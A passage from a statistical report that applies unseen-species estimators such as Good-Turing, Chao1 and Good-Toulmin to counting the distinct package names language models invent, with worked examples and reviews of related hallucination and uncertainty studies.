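Their proof starts from a population in which each name is half as common as the one before, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From the second name on, they split each name into a pair, one with a quarter of the original share and one with three-quarters, and leave open which comes first. Suppose a sample contains every name up to and including the first of some pair, and none after it. The second name of that pair is missing, with either a quarter or three-quarters of the pair's share. All later pairs are missing too, and their combined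 share equals this pair's share. The missing mass is therefore either 1.25 or 1.75 times the pair's share. Because the same sample can come from either population, any estimator must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be substantially wrong for at least one of them.

Samples like this never become negligibly rare, however much data one collects, but they may be very uncommon. The proof shows only that they make up at least 2 in 10,000 samples at certain sizes, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they did not try to find the best constants. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that large relative errors are frequent.

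The chance that the next entity is new is hard to estimate when rare names run out quickly. If shares halve from one name to the next, only a few names have an expected count near one at any given sample size. The number of singletons is then something like 0, 1 or 3, and luck can easily double it. Mourtada compares two kinds of tail. When shares fall by a constant factor from name to name, the missing mass is of the order of $1/n$, so the expected number of singletons stays roughly constant as the sample grows. When shares fall as a power $\alpha$ of the rank, the number of singletons grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$, so the relative error shrinks.

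So long tails make the estimator more dependable, although they make a defender's job harder. If invented names have such tails, as seems likely, the missing mass falls slowly. With $\alpha = 2$ it falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it from 18% at 1,000 invented mentions to 1.8% would take a total of 100,000 mentions.

An estimate of zero is particularly suspect. If no name appears exactly once in a sample of 1,000 mentions, the formula gives a missing mass of 0%, but the sample can easily have missed a name that accounts for one in every thousand invented mentions.

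### What published totals allow

This calculation requires only f1 and the number of invented mentions. Neither Churilov's paper nor the one by Spracklen and colleagues gives f1, but the totals in both limit what it can be.

Churilov found that Claude Haiku 4.5 made 1,098 invented mentions with 605 distinct names. Suppose $f_1$ of these names are singletons. Each of the other $605 - f_1$ names must have at least two mentions, so

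$$f_1 + 2\,(605 - f_1) \le 1098,$$

which gives $f_1 \ge 112$. At the other extreme, 604 names could have appeared once each, with a single name taking the remaining 494 mentions. Not all 605 can be singletons, because that would leave 493 mentions without a name. The missing mass for Haiku is therefore somewhere between 10% and 55% (own calculation). A model with Haiku's record could be almost fully explored, with nine in ten future invented mentions already on the list, or it could produce an unlisted name more than half the time.

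The same method gives no lower limit above zero for the much larger study by Spracklen and colleagues. Its 440,445 mentions are enough for each of the 205,474 names to have appeared at least twice. The estimated missing mass could be anything from 0% to 47% (own calculation).

Pooling Churilov's five models has the same problem at first, since 6,363 mentions are more than twice 2,282 names. But the paper also reports how far the models' inventions overlap. All five models invented 104 of the names, and these names account for 2,699 mentions. Another 128 names came from exactly four models, so they must have at least four mentions each, or 512 in total. That leaves 2,050 names to share at most

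$$6363 - 2699 - 512 = 3152$$

mentions. Giving two mentions to each of the 2,050 names would take 4,100, which is 948 too many. At least 948 names must therefore be singletons, and the estimated missing mass is at least 15% (own calculation).

The overlap also lowers the upper limit, because the 344 invented names that DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had in common cannot be singletons in the pool. At most 1,938 names can be singletons, which is 30% of the mentions (own calculation).

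The range of 15% to 30% applies to the next invented mention from the same mix of models and prompts. It is not an average of five separate estimates. A name that Haiku and Gemini each invented once is a singleton for each model but has two mentions in the pool, so the missing mass for a single model can be well above the figure for the pool.

These ranges are much wider than they need to be. If the paper gave Haiku's f1, the typical error of the estimate would be at most about 2.4 points, whereas the current range spans 45 points. The typical error for the pool would be about 1 point. Studies of invented entities should publish their frequency counts, both for each model and for the pool. Unlike a list of names, the counts would not help an attacker. The first few would fit on one line of a table, and the data needed to compute them already exist.

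### The same formula applied to training data

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the share of singletons differently. It counts true statements written by people that appear exactly once in a model's training data, rather than falsehoods written by the model that appear exactly once in a sample of its outputs.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from a rule. If a large share of such facts appear only once in the training data, then by the Good-Turing estimate a similar share of the facts in new text will be absent from the training data. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur in text, has to leave about that much probability for unseen facts. But it cannot tell which plausible unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber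 true ones, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model (one trained to predict text but not yet trained to be an assistant) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The theorem subtracts several corrections from the 20%. One allows for poor calibration, another for the number of possible wrong answers, and a third is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The third is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 0.5 for a billion.

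Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are avoidable once training continues past the base model. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it is not calibrated in their sense.

The theorems limit how often a model errs but have no direct bearing on how many different errors it makes. Two models could each invent 5% of the packages they mention, one by repeating the same ten names and the other by making up a new name each time. The missing mass would be close to zero for the first model and close to 100% for the second.

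The training-data argument may not explain why models invent package names. Kalai and Vempala note that references to books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. The same presumably applies to well-known software packages, whose names recur in documentation, tutorials and code.

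## Minimum estimates of the total number

In the worked sample, names not yet recorded make up an estimated 18% of future invented mentions. That 18% could be spread over a hundred names or a hundred million. Three simple formulas estimate the total number of names from the frequency counts, giving 366, 480 and 660 for this sample. The estimates differ because each formula divides the 18% among a different number of unrecorded names.

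### Three formulas

The first formula divides the number of distinct names seen, $D$, by the coverage:

$$\frac{D}{1 - f_1/n} = \frac{300}{0.82} = 366.$$

If all names were equally common, a sample that had found 82% of the probability would also have found 82% of the names. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993), in *Estimating the Number of Species*, a review of the statistical literature, point out that this assumption is rarely realistic. It certainly isn't here. If 66 unseen names shared the missing 18% equally, we would expect each to appear 2.7 times in 1,000 mentions, and a name that common has only a 6.5% chance of not appearing at all. The formula goes wrong because five very common names account for 28% of the mentions, which raises the coverage without giving any information about how many rare names there are.

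One remedy is to count the common names as fully observed and apply the estimator only to the rare ones, which *A Truncation Model for Estimating Species Richness* (Koladjo, Ohannessian and Gassiat, 2019) describes as the usual practice for species. But the result depends on the chosen cut-off. The estimate for the worked sample rises from 366 to 399 if names seen more than ten times count as common, and to 500 if names seen more than five times do.

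The second formula is the first-order jackknife, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978 for estimating animal populations from repeated trapping. Suppose we remove one mention at random. The number of distinct names falls by one if that mention was a singleton, so on average it falls by $f_1/n$, or 0.18. The jackknife assumes that the number of missing names is inversely proportional to the sample size, $a/n$ for some constant $a$. Going from 999 mentions to 1,000 then finds $a/999 - a/1000$ new names. Setting this equal to 0.18 gives $a/1000 = 179.8$ missing names, and in general

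$$D + \frac{n-1}{n} f_1 = 300 + 179.8 = 480.$$

The jackknife assumes that doubling the sample halves the number of missing names, which is far too optimistic for a long tail. Its estimate can also never exceed twice the number of names already seen. Nor is the estimate a true minimum, because it can exceed the actual total. If there were 100 equally common names and we expected three mentions of each, a sample would contain about 95 of them, including 15 that appeared only once, and the jackknife would give 110.

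The third formula, Chao1, starts from the singletons. By the Good-Turing method, the 180 singletons together account for about 9% of future mentions, or one in 2,000 each. The unseen names are probably no more common than that, since they did not appear even once. If each of them also accounted for one in 2,000 mentions, it would take 360 of them to make up the missing 18%. If they are rarer, it would take more. Written out, the estimate is

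$$D + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = 300 + 359.6 = 660.$$

| Estimator | Total | Unseen names | Mentions per 1,000 for each unseen name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names divided by coverage | 366 | 66 | 2.7 |
| First-order jackknife | 480 | 180 | 1.0 |
| Chao1 | 660 | 360 | 0.5 |

The statistician Anne Chao derived the formula in 1984 and a similar one for trapping data in 1987. According to *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017), other fields rarely used either formula until ecologists adopted them in 1994 and named them Chao1 and Chao2. Chao2 counts how many sampling units, such as traps, contain each species, instead of counting individual mentions. For a language model, the natural unit is a response, so a name that appears five times in one response counts once. Chao and Colwell recommend this kind of count for flocks and herds, because their members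 do not turn up independently.

### Why Chao1 is a lower bound

Let $q_i$ be the share of invented mentions that go to name $i$. In a sample of $n$ independent mentions, the expected numbers of names seen zero times, once and twice are

$$E[f_0] = \sum_i (1-q_i)^n, \qquad E[f_1] = n\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}, \qquad E[f_2] = \binom{n}{2}\sum_i q_i^2(1-q_i)^{n-2}.$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that $\left(\sum a_i b_i\right)^2 \le \sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2$ for any two lists of numbers. Take $a_i = (1-q_i)^{n/2}$ and $b_i = q_i(1-q_i)^{n/2-1}$. The sum of the products $a_i b_i$ is then $E[f_1]/n$, the sum of the $a_i^2$ is $E[f_0]$, and the sum of the $b_i^2$ is $E[f_2]$ divided by the number of pairs. So

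$$\left(\frac{E[f_1]}{n}\right)^2 \le E[f_0]\,\frac{E[f_2]}{n(n-1)/2},$$

and rearranging gives

$$E[f_0] \ge \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2E[f_2]}.$$

Chao1 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones. When $f_2$ is zero, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ is undefined, so Chao and Colwell use $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ instead.

The two sides are equal only when $b_i$ is the same multiple of $a_i$ for every name, which requires all the $q_i$ to be equal. Any difference in probability pushes the true number of unseen names above the bound. Koladjo and colleagues show that Chao1 amounts to fitting a single expected count to the names seen once or twice and ignoring the rest. In the worked sample that expected count is 0.5, which would predict 7.5 names seen three times and about one seen four times. The sample actually has 20 and 12, so the names clearly differ in probability and the true total is probably well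 above 660.

How far the true total exceeds the Chao1 estimate depends on the tail of rare names. In the made-up frame described earlier, a million of the names each have a probability of one in a billion. After 100,000 responses, an observer would expect to have seen about 743 different names, 468 of them once and 184 twice. Chao1 then gives a minimum of about 1,340 names, while the frame contains 1,001,011.

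Using more of the frequency counts can tighten the bound. In *An improved nonparametric lower bound of species richness via a modified Good–Turing frequency formula*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2014) also use the numbers of species seen three and four times. This raises the minimum for the worked sample to 719 (own calculation). They argue that an accurate lower bound is more useful in practice than an inaccurate estimate of the total.

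Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, derive a series of increasing lower bounds. The first, Chao1, allows for one level of frequency. The second allows for two levels and matches the first four frequency counts exactly. It gives 836 names for the worked sample (own calculation). The third does not exist for this sample because no name appeared six times. Each successive bound is closer to the total on average, but its estimate is more erratic.

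Two of Mao and Lindsay's examples show when the choice of formula matters. In an Indian village with a cholera epidemic, 55 households had recorded cases, and the task was to estimate the total number of infected households. The counts fitted a single underlying rate of cases per household, and the estimates ranged only from 82 to 88. The second example looks much more like invented names. In it, 2,586 fragments of genetic material came from 1,825 genes, of which 1,434 appeared once. Dividing by coverage gives about 4,100 genes, Chao1 gives about 5,900, and Mao and Lindsay's estimate is 7,392. One older estimator gives nearly 10,000, and another gives a negative number.

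### The interval around Chao1

Another 1,000 mentions from the same model would have different frequency counts and so a different Chao1. The usual variance formula, with $r = f_1/f_2$, is

$$V = f_2\left(\frac{r^2}{2} + r^3 + \frac{r^4}{4}\right).$$

For the worked sample $r = 4$ and $V = 45 \times (8 + 64 + 64) = 6120$, so the standard error is 78 names. The usual 95% interval does not simply add and subtract a multiple of this, because the lower end could then fall below the number of names already seen. It divides and multiplies the estimated number of unseen names, $\hat f_0$, by

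$$K = \exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + V/\hat f_0^{\,2}\right)}\right) = 1.52.$$

The result runs from $300 + 360/1.52$ to $300 + 360 \times 1.52$, or from 536 to 848.

The interval from 536 to 848 covers only the sampling error in estimating the lower bound. It leaves out the gap between the bound and the total, so it does not mean that the total is probably between 536 and 848 names. In the made-up frame with 1,001,011 names, the same formula gives an interval from about 1,210 to 1,500. The upper end is too low by a factor of more than 600, and collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal this. The interval also assumes independent mentions and correct counts. False singletons cause especially large errors because the formula squares $f_1$.

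Even the minimum number of false package names is hard to estimate from published studies. The overlaps between the five models in Churilov's study imply that between 948 and 1,938 of the 2,282 pooled names were singletons, which gives a jackknife estimate of between about 3,200 and 4,200. Chao1 also requires the number of names seen exactly twice. Without that number, the published totals are consistent with a Chao1 estimate anywhere from about 2,700 to 1.9 million (own calculation), although the upper figure assumes that no name appeared exactly twice, which is unlikely. Publishing that number would resolve the uncertainty.

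### Why there is no upper limit

Suppose the model behind the worked sample can also invent a million further names, which together account for a proportion of 0.00001 of its invented mentions in the long run. The chance that at least one of them appears in 1,000 mentions is $1 - 0.99999^{1000}$, or about 1%. About 99 samples in 100 would therefore look the same as samples from a model that lacks the extra names. The same holds for a trillion extra names with the same combined probability. So for any finite upper limit calculated from the sample, there is a larger population that would have been almost as likely to produce the same data.

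For language models this is close to the normal case, since unrestricted sampling leaves a huge number of names nearly impossible but not quite.

Bunge and Fitzpatrick give the same reason why the problem is hard to solve statistically. Mao and Lindsay turn it into theorems about the odds that a class goes undetected. They show that if a method reliably gives a finite upper limit for some population, there are other populations for which its interval almost never contains the true odds. A method that is right at least 95% of the time for every population has to give an infinite upper limit in at least 95% of samples from any population.

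Their result for the total number itself is slightly weaker, because the number of classes found gives a little information about the number that exist. If a sample has found half of all names, a valid 95% upper limit must be infinite in at least about 60% of samples (own calculation from their bound). Lower limits do not have this problem. In the gene example, Mao and Lindsay get a cautious 95% lower limit of about 4,400 genes without assuming anything about how the frequencies vary.

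Minimum estimates are also worse than horizon counts for comparing models. If Chao1 is 5,000 for one model and 10,000 for another, the first may still be able to invent far more names if most of them are too rare to affect the sample.

### Can a model of the tail supply the limit?

Many statisticians estimate the total, rather than a minimum, by assuming a shape for the distribution of frequencies. Bunge and Fitzpatrick review several such models. Some assume that frequencies follow Zipf's law, or a variant of it, down to the rarest class. Others, which they prefer, describe the frequencies with a flexible curve that has two or three parameters. Fitting the curve to the data gives an estimate of the number of unseen classes.

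This approach has a reasonable defence. *On Identifiability in Capture-Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives a general condition under which the data determine the distribution within a chosen family of curves, and therefore the total. If there were good independent grounds for choosing one family, a researcher could justifiably use it to extrapolate.

The family is hard to choose. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, argues that reasonable models can predict practically the same observations from populations of very different sizes, so even very large samples cannot settle which model is right. In an example from a follow-up, Link (2004), *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, researchers trap animals on five occasions, and some animals are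 easier to catch than others. Two standard curves for this variation, the beta and the logit-normal, predict almost the same results. Under both, about 38.1% of the captured animals are caught once, 23.1% are caught twice, and so on, with differences of about 0.1 percentage points between the curves. But if the researchers have caught 100 different animals, the logit-normal curve implies that 83 remain uncaught, while the beta curve implies 156.

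The problem remains even if no animal is nearly impossible to catch. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six occasions. Two different populations then produce exactly the same distribution of captures, so no amount of data could tell them apart. For 100 captured animals, one population implies 22 uncaught and the other 15, which is a smaller gap than before.

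The worked sample allows an even larger disagreement. The table shows two models of its rarer names, both fitted to the names seen at most five times. The first has two groups of names, one rare and one fairly common. The second has an endless tail, in which a name's frequency eventually falls inversely with the 2.5 power of its rank (own calculations).

| Times a name appears | Worked sample | Two groups | Endless tail |
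|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Implied total | | 836 | infinite |

The differences from the sample are well within what chance would produce, so the frequency counts give no reason to prefer 836 to infinity.

Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, reply to Link that the complete likelihood, which keeps the population size as an unknown and does not condition on the animals caught, can overcome the problem. This likelihood uses information that Link's argument leaves out. But Mao and Lindsay's theorem for the total already accounts for that information in their own setting, and shows that it adds little unless the sample includes most of the classes.

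Parametric models are still useful for studying invented names, though not reliable for estimating the total. An evaluator can test a fitted curve by asking the language model another million questions and comparing the number of new names with the prediction, whereas an ecologist may be unable to collect a second sample. A curve that passes this test deserves some trust for the next million questions, but it is still only a guess about names too rare to appear in either sample.

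### Counting the meanings of ten answers

Several recent studies apply these estimators to language models on a much smaller scale. They sample about ten answers to a single question and estimate how many different meanings the model's answers could have. A model that gives many different answers to a factual question is probably unsure, so a high estimate can warn of a false answer. The estimate includes true answers, so it is not a count of invented entities.

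McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. A smaller language model then sorted the answers into classes, putting two answers together if each implied the other. To estimate the total number of classes, they divided the number seen by the Good-Turing coverage, which for $k$ classes in $n$ answers is

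$$\frac{k}{1 - f_1/n} = \frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

This formula, which gave 366 for the worked sample, often fails with ten answers. If all ten differ, it divides by zero, and if no class appears exactly once, it returns the number of classes seen. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate, based on a network in which similar answers have strong links. Their hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates, or the network estimate alone when all ten answers differ.

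The published errors are for entropy, not the number of classes. Entropy, $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely probability is spread over the classes, and is zero when all the model's answers have the same meaning. Estimating entropy from the observed frequencies alone gave an average squared error of 1.04 over the 20 combinations of model and question set. An established correction based on Good-Turing coverage reduced this to 0.70, and the hybrid reduced it to 0.51 (averages calculated for this report). The hybrid had the smallest error in all 20 combinations. The estimated number of classes was also one of the better predictors of a wrong answer among the 11 methods compared.

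The method works for its purpose, but McCabe and colleagues conflate two measures of coverage. They define coverage as the share of all classes that appear in the sample, but they use $1 - f_1/n$, which estimates the share of total probability that those classes hold. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies ecological estimators to automated software testing, calls the first "species coverage" and the second "sample coverage". The two are equal when all classes are equally likely, but an appendix to McCabe and colleagues' paper illustrates how they differ when class probabilities follow Zipf's law.

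Coverage by probability can be much higher than coverage by count. Suppose a model gives one answer 91% of the time and nine other answers 1% of the time each. Ten draws will on average find about 92% of the probability but only 1.9 of the ten classes, or 19%. The formula then gives about two classes instead of ten (own calculation). Since common classes tend to appear first, coverage by probability is on average at least as high as coverage by count, so using it in place of coverage by count makes the estimate too low. Taking the larger of two estimates offsets some of the shortfall, but not necessarily the right amount.

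Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, do report errors in the number of classes. Their estimator, SHADE, also combines Good-Turing coverage with a network of similar answers, but changes the recipe according to the coverage. When coverage is low, it uses a smooth version of the larger of the two estimates. When coverage is high, it takes an average weighted by coverage, in which the Good-Turing correction cancels out: multiplying $k/C$ by the coverage $C$ leaves $k$, the number of classes seen. (A final adjustment adds $(k-1)/2n$ in the formula, although the text describes it as a subtraction. With ten answers it is less than half a class either way.)

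The table gives the average error, in classes, for different numbers of answers per question. The hybrid in the third row is the same type as the one McCabe and colleagues use.

| Estimator | 5 answers | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes seen | 4.18 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
| Classes divided by coverage | 3.66 | 3.30 | 1.43 |
| Hybrid | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.38 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 3.01 | 1.14 |

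SHADE has a clear advantage at five answers but almost none at ten. At ten answers, every method is still off by about three classes, and counting the classes seen is only about 0.6 classes worse than the best method.

Those errors also depend on the number used as the true total. Nobody knows how many meanings a model could give to a question, so Pan and colleagues compared each estimate with the number found in 100 answers. A meaning with a probability of 1 in 200 has a 61% chance of being absent from 100 answers, and an estimator that correctly allowed for it would be penalized. They also drew the smaller samples from the same 100 answers, so the error of a plain count must fall to zero as the sample size approaches 100, however many meanings remain unseen. In effect, the table shows how well each method predicts a horizon count for 100 answers.

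McCabe and colleagues likewise treat the entropy of 100 answers as the true value. They justify this by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each further batch of ten changes the estimated distribution very little. This argument is reasonable for entropy, because rare classes contribute little to it. It would not work for the number of classes, because a meaning that appears once in a thousand answers counts as much as one that appears in half of them.

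A more recent method, *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), also focuses on entropy. It starts with a guess at the missing mass, $m$, scales down the observed frequencies to make room for it, and divides it equally among an estimated number of unseen classes. It then calculates how much mass a sample from such a population would be expected to miss, and adjusts $m$ until the two are equal. In simulations with samples of ten from 72 known distributions, SENECA had the lowest average error for every type of distribution when there were more classes than draws. These tests compared the estimates with the true entropy, which was known, instead of a 100-answer substitute.

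SENECA still needs a starting number of unseen classes, which it caps at about 32 for ten answers. McCabe and Huang treat anything above 35 classes as risky with ten draws, citing a result by Wu and Yang on how many draws it takes to estimate the number of classes reliably. That result assumes that no class has a probability below a known minimum. SENECA performs well with more than 35 classes because entropy hardly depends on the rarest ones. Adding the million names with a combined probability of 0.00001 to the worked sample's population would raise its entropy by about 0.0002.

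## Predicting how many new entities more sampling would reveal

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. This number is easier to estimate than the total number of species, because species too rare to turn up in the next two years don't affect it. The equivalent for a language model is the horizon count, which is the number of unlisted names that the next 1,000 or 10,000 invented mentions will contain.

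Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reprint part of Corbet's table. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. Fisher's answer appeared in 1943, and in 1956 I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin improved on it with a formula that alternately adds and subtracts these counts:

$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75.$$

This sum stops at species caught 15 times. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) gives the counts up to 30, which bring the sum to 82 (own calculation). Its table also includes 304 species that Corbet never caught, so he could expect to find about a quarter of these by doubling his effort. Chao1, the minimum estimate from the previous section, gives 94 missing species for the same data, which is correct as a minimum but less than a third of 304.

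In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. They treated his surviving works as a first sample and imagined finding more of his works. Ma and Yang cite that study for a figure of 66,534 words for his whole vocabulary. Estimating a whole vocabulary means predicting far beyond a second sample of the same size, which the simple alternating sum cannot do.

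### The Good-Toulmin series

Suppose we expect a sample of the current size to contain $\lambda_i$ mentions of name $i$. If mentions arrive independently, the name is absent from the sample with probability $e^{-\lambda_i}$, and it appears in a further sample $t$ times as large with probability $1 - e^{-t\lambda_i}$. The expected number of new names is therefore

$$U(t) = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(1 - e^{-t\lambda_i}\right).$$

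We don't know any of the $\lambda_i$, but we can expand the bracket as a series:

$$1 - e^{-t\lambda_i} = t\lambda_i - \frac{t^2\lambda_i^2}{2!} + \frac{t^3\lambda_i^3}{3!} - \dots$$

The expected number of names seen exactly $k$ times is $\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\lambda_i^k/k!$, so each term of the series becomes a frequency count. Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives the Good-Toulmin estimate:

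$$\hat U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - t^4 f_4 + \dots$$

For one more mention, $t = 1/n$ and the first term is $f_1/n$, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass. For larger samples, the first term gives the number of new names we would find if they kept appearing at the current rate, and the later terms correct for names found during the extra sampling.

Doubling the worked sample means collecting another 1,000 invented mentions, or about 20,000 package mentions in all. With $t = 1$ the series gives

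$$180 - 45 + 20 - 12 + 8 - 30 - 5 = 116$$

new names, for a total of about 416. Another common way to extrapolate treats Chao1's 360 unseen names as equally common, at one in 2,000 mentions each. About 142 of them should then appear in 1,000 mentions.

The gap between 116 and 142 is partly due to chance. Thirty names in the worked sample appeared ten times each, and the five most common names also have even counts, so together they subtract 35 from the estimate, although names this common provide little information about unseen ones. If the thirty had each appeared eleven times, the series would have given 176.

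In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) estimates the variance of this kind of error as $\hat U(t)$ plus $t^{2k}$ for every name seen $k$ times. At $t = 1$, each of the 300 seen names adds one, so the variance is 116 + 300 = 416 and the standard error is about 20. The 95% prediction interval runs from 76 to 156 new names and includes the Chao-based figure. The interval assumes that mentions are independent and that the sample is large. Eriksson also proves that for $t$ up to 1, the worst-case squared error of the Good-Toulmin estimate is at most twice that of the best possible method.

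### Smoothing the series

The series fails soon after $t$ passes 1, because a name seen 76 times contributes $-t^{76}$. The worked sample gives about −1,990 new names at $t = 1.1$ and −76 sextillion at $t = 2$. The estimate is still right on average, even at $t = 2$, but its variance is so large that a single result is useless.

Dropping the later terms doesn't solve the problem. A sum cut off after an odd number of terms tends to be too high and one cut off after an even number too low, sometimes by a lot. Smoothing averages over many cut-off points, so that these errors mostly cancel. If $L$ is a random cut-off, the smoothed estimate is

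$$\hat U_L(t) = -\sum_{k \geq 1} (-t)^k\,P(L \geq k)\,f_k.$$

Efron and Thisted had reached a formula of this kind by another route, a standard method for making alternating series converge faster. Orlitsky and colleagues show that their formula amounts to drawing $L$ from a binomial distribution, the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, with success probability $1/(1+t)$. They also prove the first guarantees for it and propose a better success probability, $2/(2+t)$. For the worked sample at $t = 2$, their rule gives four trials with a success probability of one half. The chances that $L$ is at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 15/16, 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16, so the estimate is

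$$360\cdot\tfrac{15}{16} - 180\cdot\tfrac{11}{16} + 160\cdot\tfrac{5}{16} - 192\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} = 252.$$

Orlitsky and colleagues predicted the number of distinct words in *Hamlet* well from a fifth of the play, which corresponds to $t = 4$. The results were similar whether they chose the words at random or used the opening of the play. Ma and Yang tested shorter-range predictions on Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, using 60 at a time to predict the number of new words in the others. Their method, which fits a whole distribution of word frequencies by maximum likelihood, was more accurate than the smoothed series, especially for $t$ of 1 or more. However, they had given it a figure of 66,534 for Shakespeare's vocabulary, and the remaining sonnets allow $t$ to reach only about 1.6.

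The errors of smoothed estimates are also hard to judge. Eriksson drew samples of 1,000 from several known populations and built nominal 95% intervals around the usual smoothed estimate. When frequencies followed Zipf's law with exponent 2, the intervals contained the true number of new classes in 93% of trials at $t = 2$ and 90% at $t = 5$. With exponent 1.5 and 10,000 classes, coverage was 91% at $t = 2$ and 56% at $t = 5$. For American surnames, it was 48% and 0%. Eriksson also tried choosing the weights on $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on to minimise the worst-case error. The resulting intervals contained the true number in about 95% of trials in all these cases, but in only 78% at $t = 5$ for a population of 5,000 equally common classes.

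### How far a forecast can reach

The table compares five forecasts for the worked sample. The two-group model is the one from the previous section that implies 836 names in total. The last column is based on a power-law tail, where the number of distinct names grows as a power of the sample size. Eriksson recommends estimating the exponent as the share of names that are singletons, here 180/300 = 0.6, which gives $300\,[(1+t)^{0.6} - 1]$ new names.

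| Size of further sample ($t$) | Good-Toulmin | 360 equally common unseen names | Two groups | Smoothed | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 80 | 81 | – | 83 |
| 1 | 116 | 142 | 147 | – | 155 |
| 2 | −7.6 × 10²² | 228 | 252 | 252 | 280 |
| 5 | −1.3 × 10⁵³ | 330 | 425 | 435 | 579 |
| 100 | −10¹⁵² | 360 | 536 | 1,229 | 4,483 |

The methods nearly agree on how many new names 50% more mentions would reveal. At $t = 5$, the power law predicts 1.4 times as many new names as the two-group model, and at $t = 100$ it predicts more than eight times as many. The smoothed estimate of 1,229 does little to settle the disagreement, because adding just one name seen four times to the sample would lower it by 215.

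Orlitsky and colleagues prove that reliable forecasts are possible only up to a $t$ of the order of $\log n$, whatever the method. They measure error as a fraction of $nt$, the number of new names if every future mention introduced one. The worst-case squared error of a smoothed estimate is at most about $n^{-1/t}$, up to a constant. At $t = 2$ this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. At $t = \ln n$ it is $1/e$, or 0.37, however large the sample. By comparison, always guessing $nt/2$, without looking at the data, has a squared error of at most 0.25. They also show that no estimator can have a worst-case squared error below $n^{-c/t}$, for some constant $c$.

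The limit on how far ahead a method can forecast follows from a limit on estimating the total number of names. Suppose every name has at least some known minimum probability. A forecast for a long enough future sample would then count practically all the unseen names, and adding the names already seen would give the total. Earlier results establish the minimum number of mentions needed to estimate that total. A method that could forecast too far ahead would estimate it from fewer mentions, which is impossible.

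Increasing a sample from 1,000 invented mentions to a million only doubles $\ln n$, from 6.9 to 13.8. The standard of reliability is also lax, because in the worked sample at $t = 5$, an error of 10% of $nt$ is 500 names, more than the forecast itself.

This range is short for a registry. If a model answers a million programming questions a day, it produces five times as many answers in a day as Churilov collected from five models, and about 1,800 times as many in a year. A sample of that size would barely support a forecast for the coming day, and a forecast for the year would depend almost entirely on assumptions about the tail.

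*Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) had already shown, with a more complicated estimator, that assuming a power law can greatly extend the range. It is unknown whether invented names follow a power law closely enough for this to work. The power-law methods were not consistently better than the others, even for large $t$, in Eriksson's tests on the text of *Hamlet* and on data about butterflies, messages, genome fragments and trading cards.

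### KnowSum: how many theorems does a model know?

The largest application of these methods to language models counts true items. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, argue that a test sees only part of what a model knows, because rare items may not surface even after hundreds of queries. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
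2. Check each item in the answers against outside sources and discard those that fail, including hallucinations.
3. Merge different names for the same item, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, and so on.
5. Use the Efron-Thisted formula to predict how many new items would appear in $t$ times as many queries, and add them to the items seen.

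Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, at a temperature of 1. They accepted a theorem if they found it in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki. They set $t = 100$ and treated the resulting total as an estimate of everything the model knows. They divided the number of items seen by this total to get the "seen knowledge ratio".

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
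|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 |
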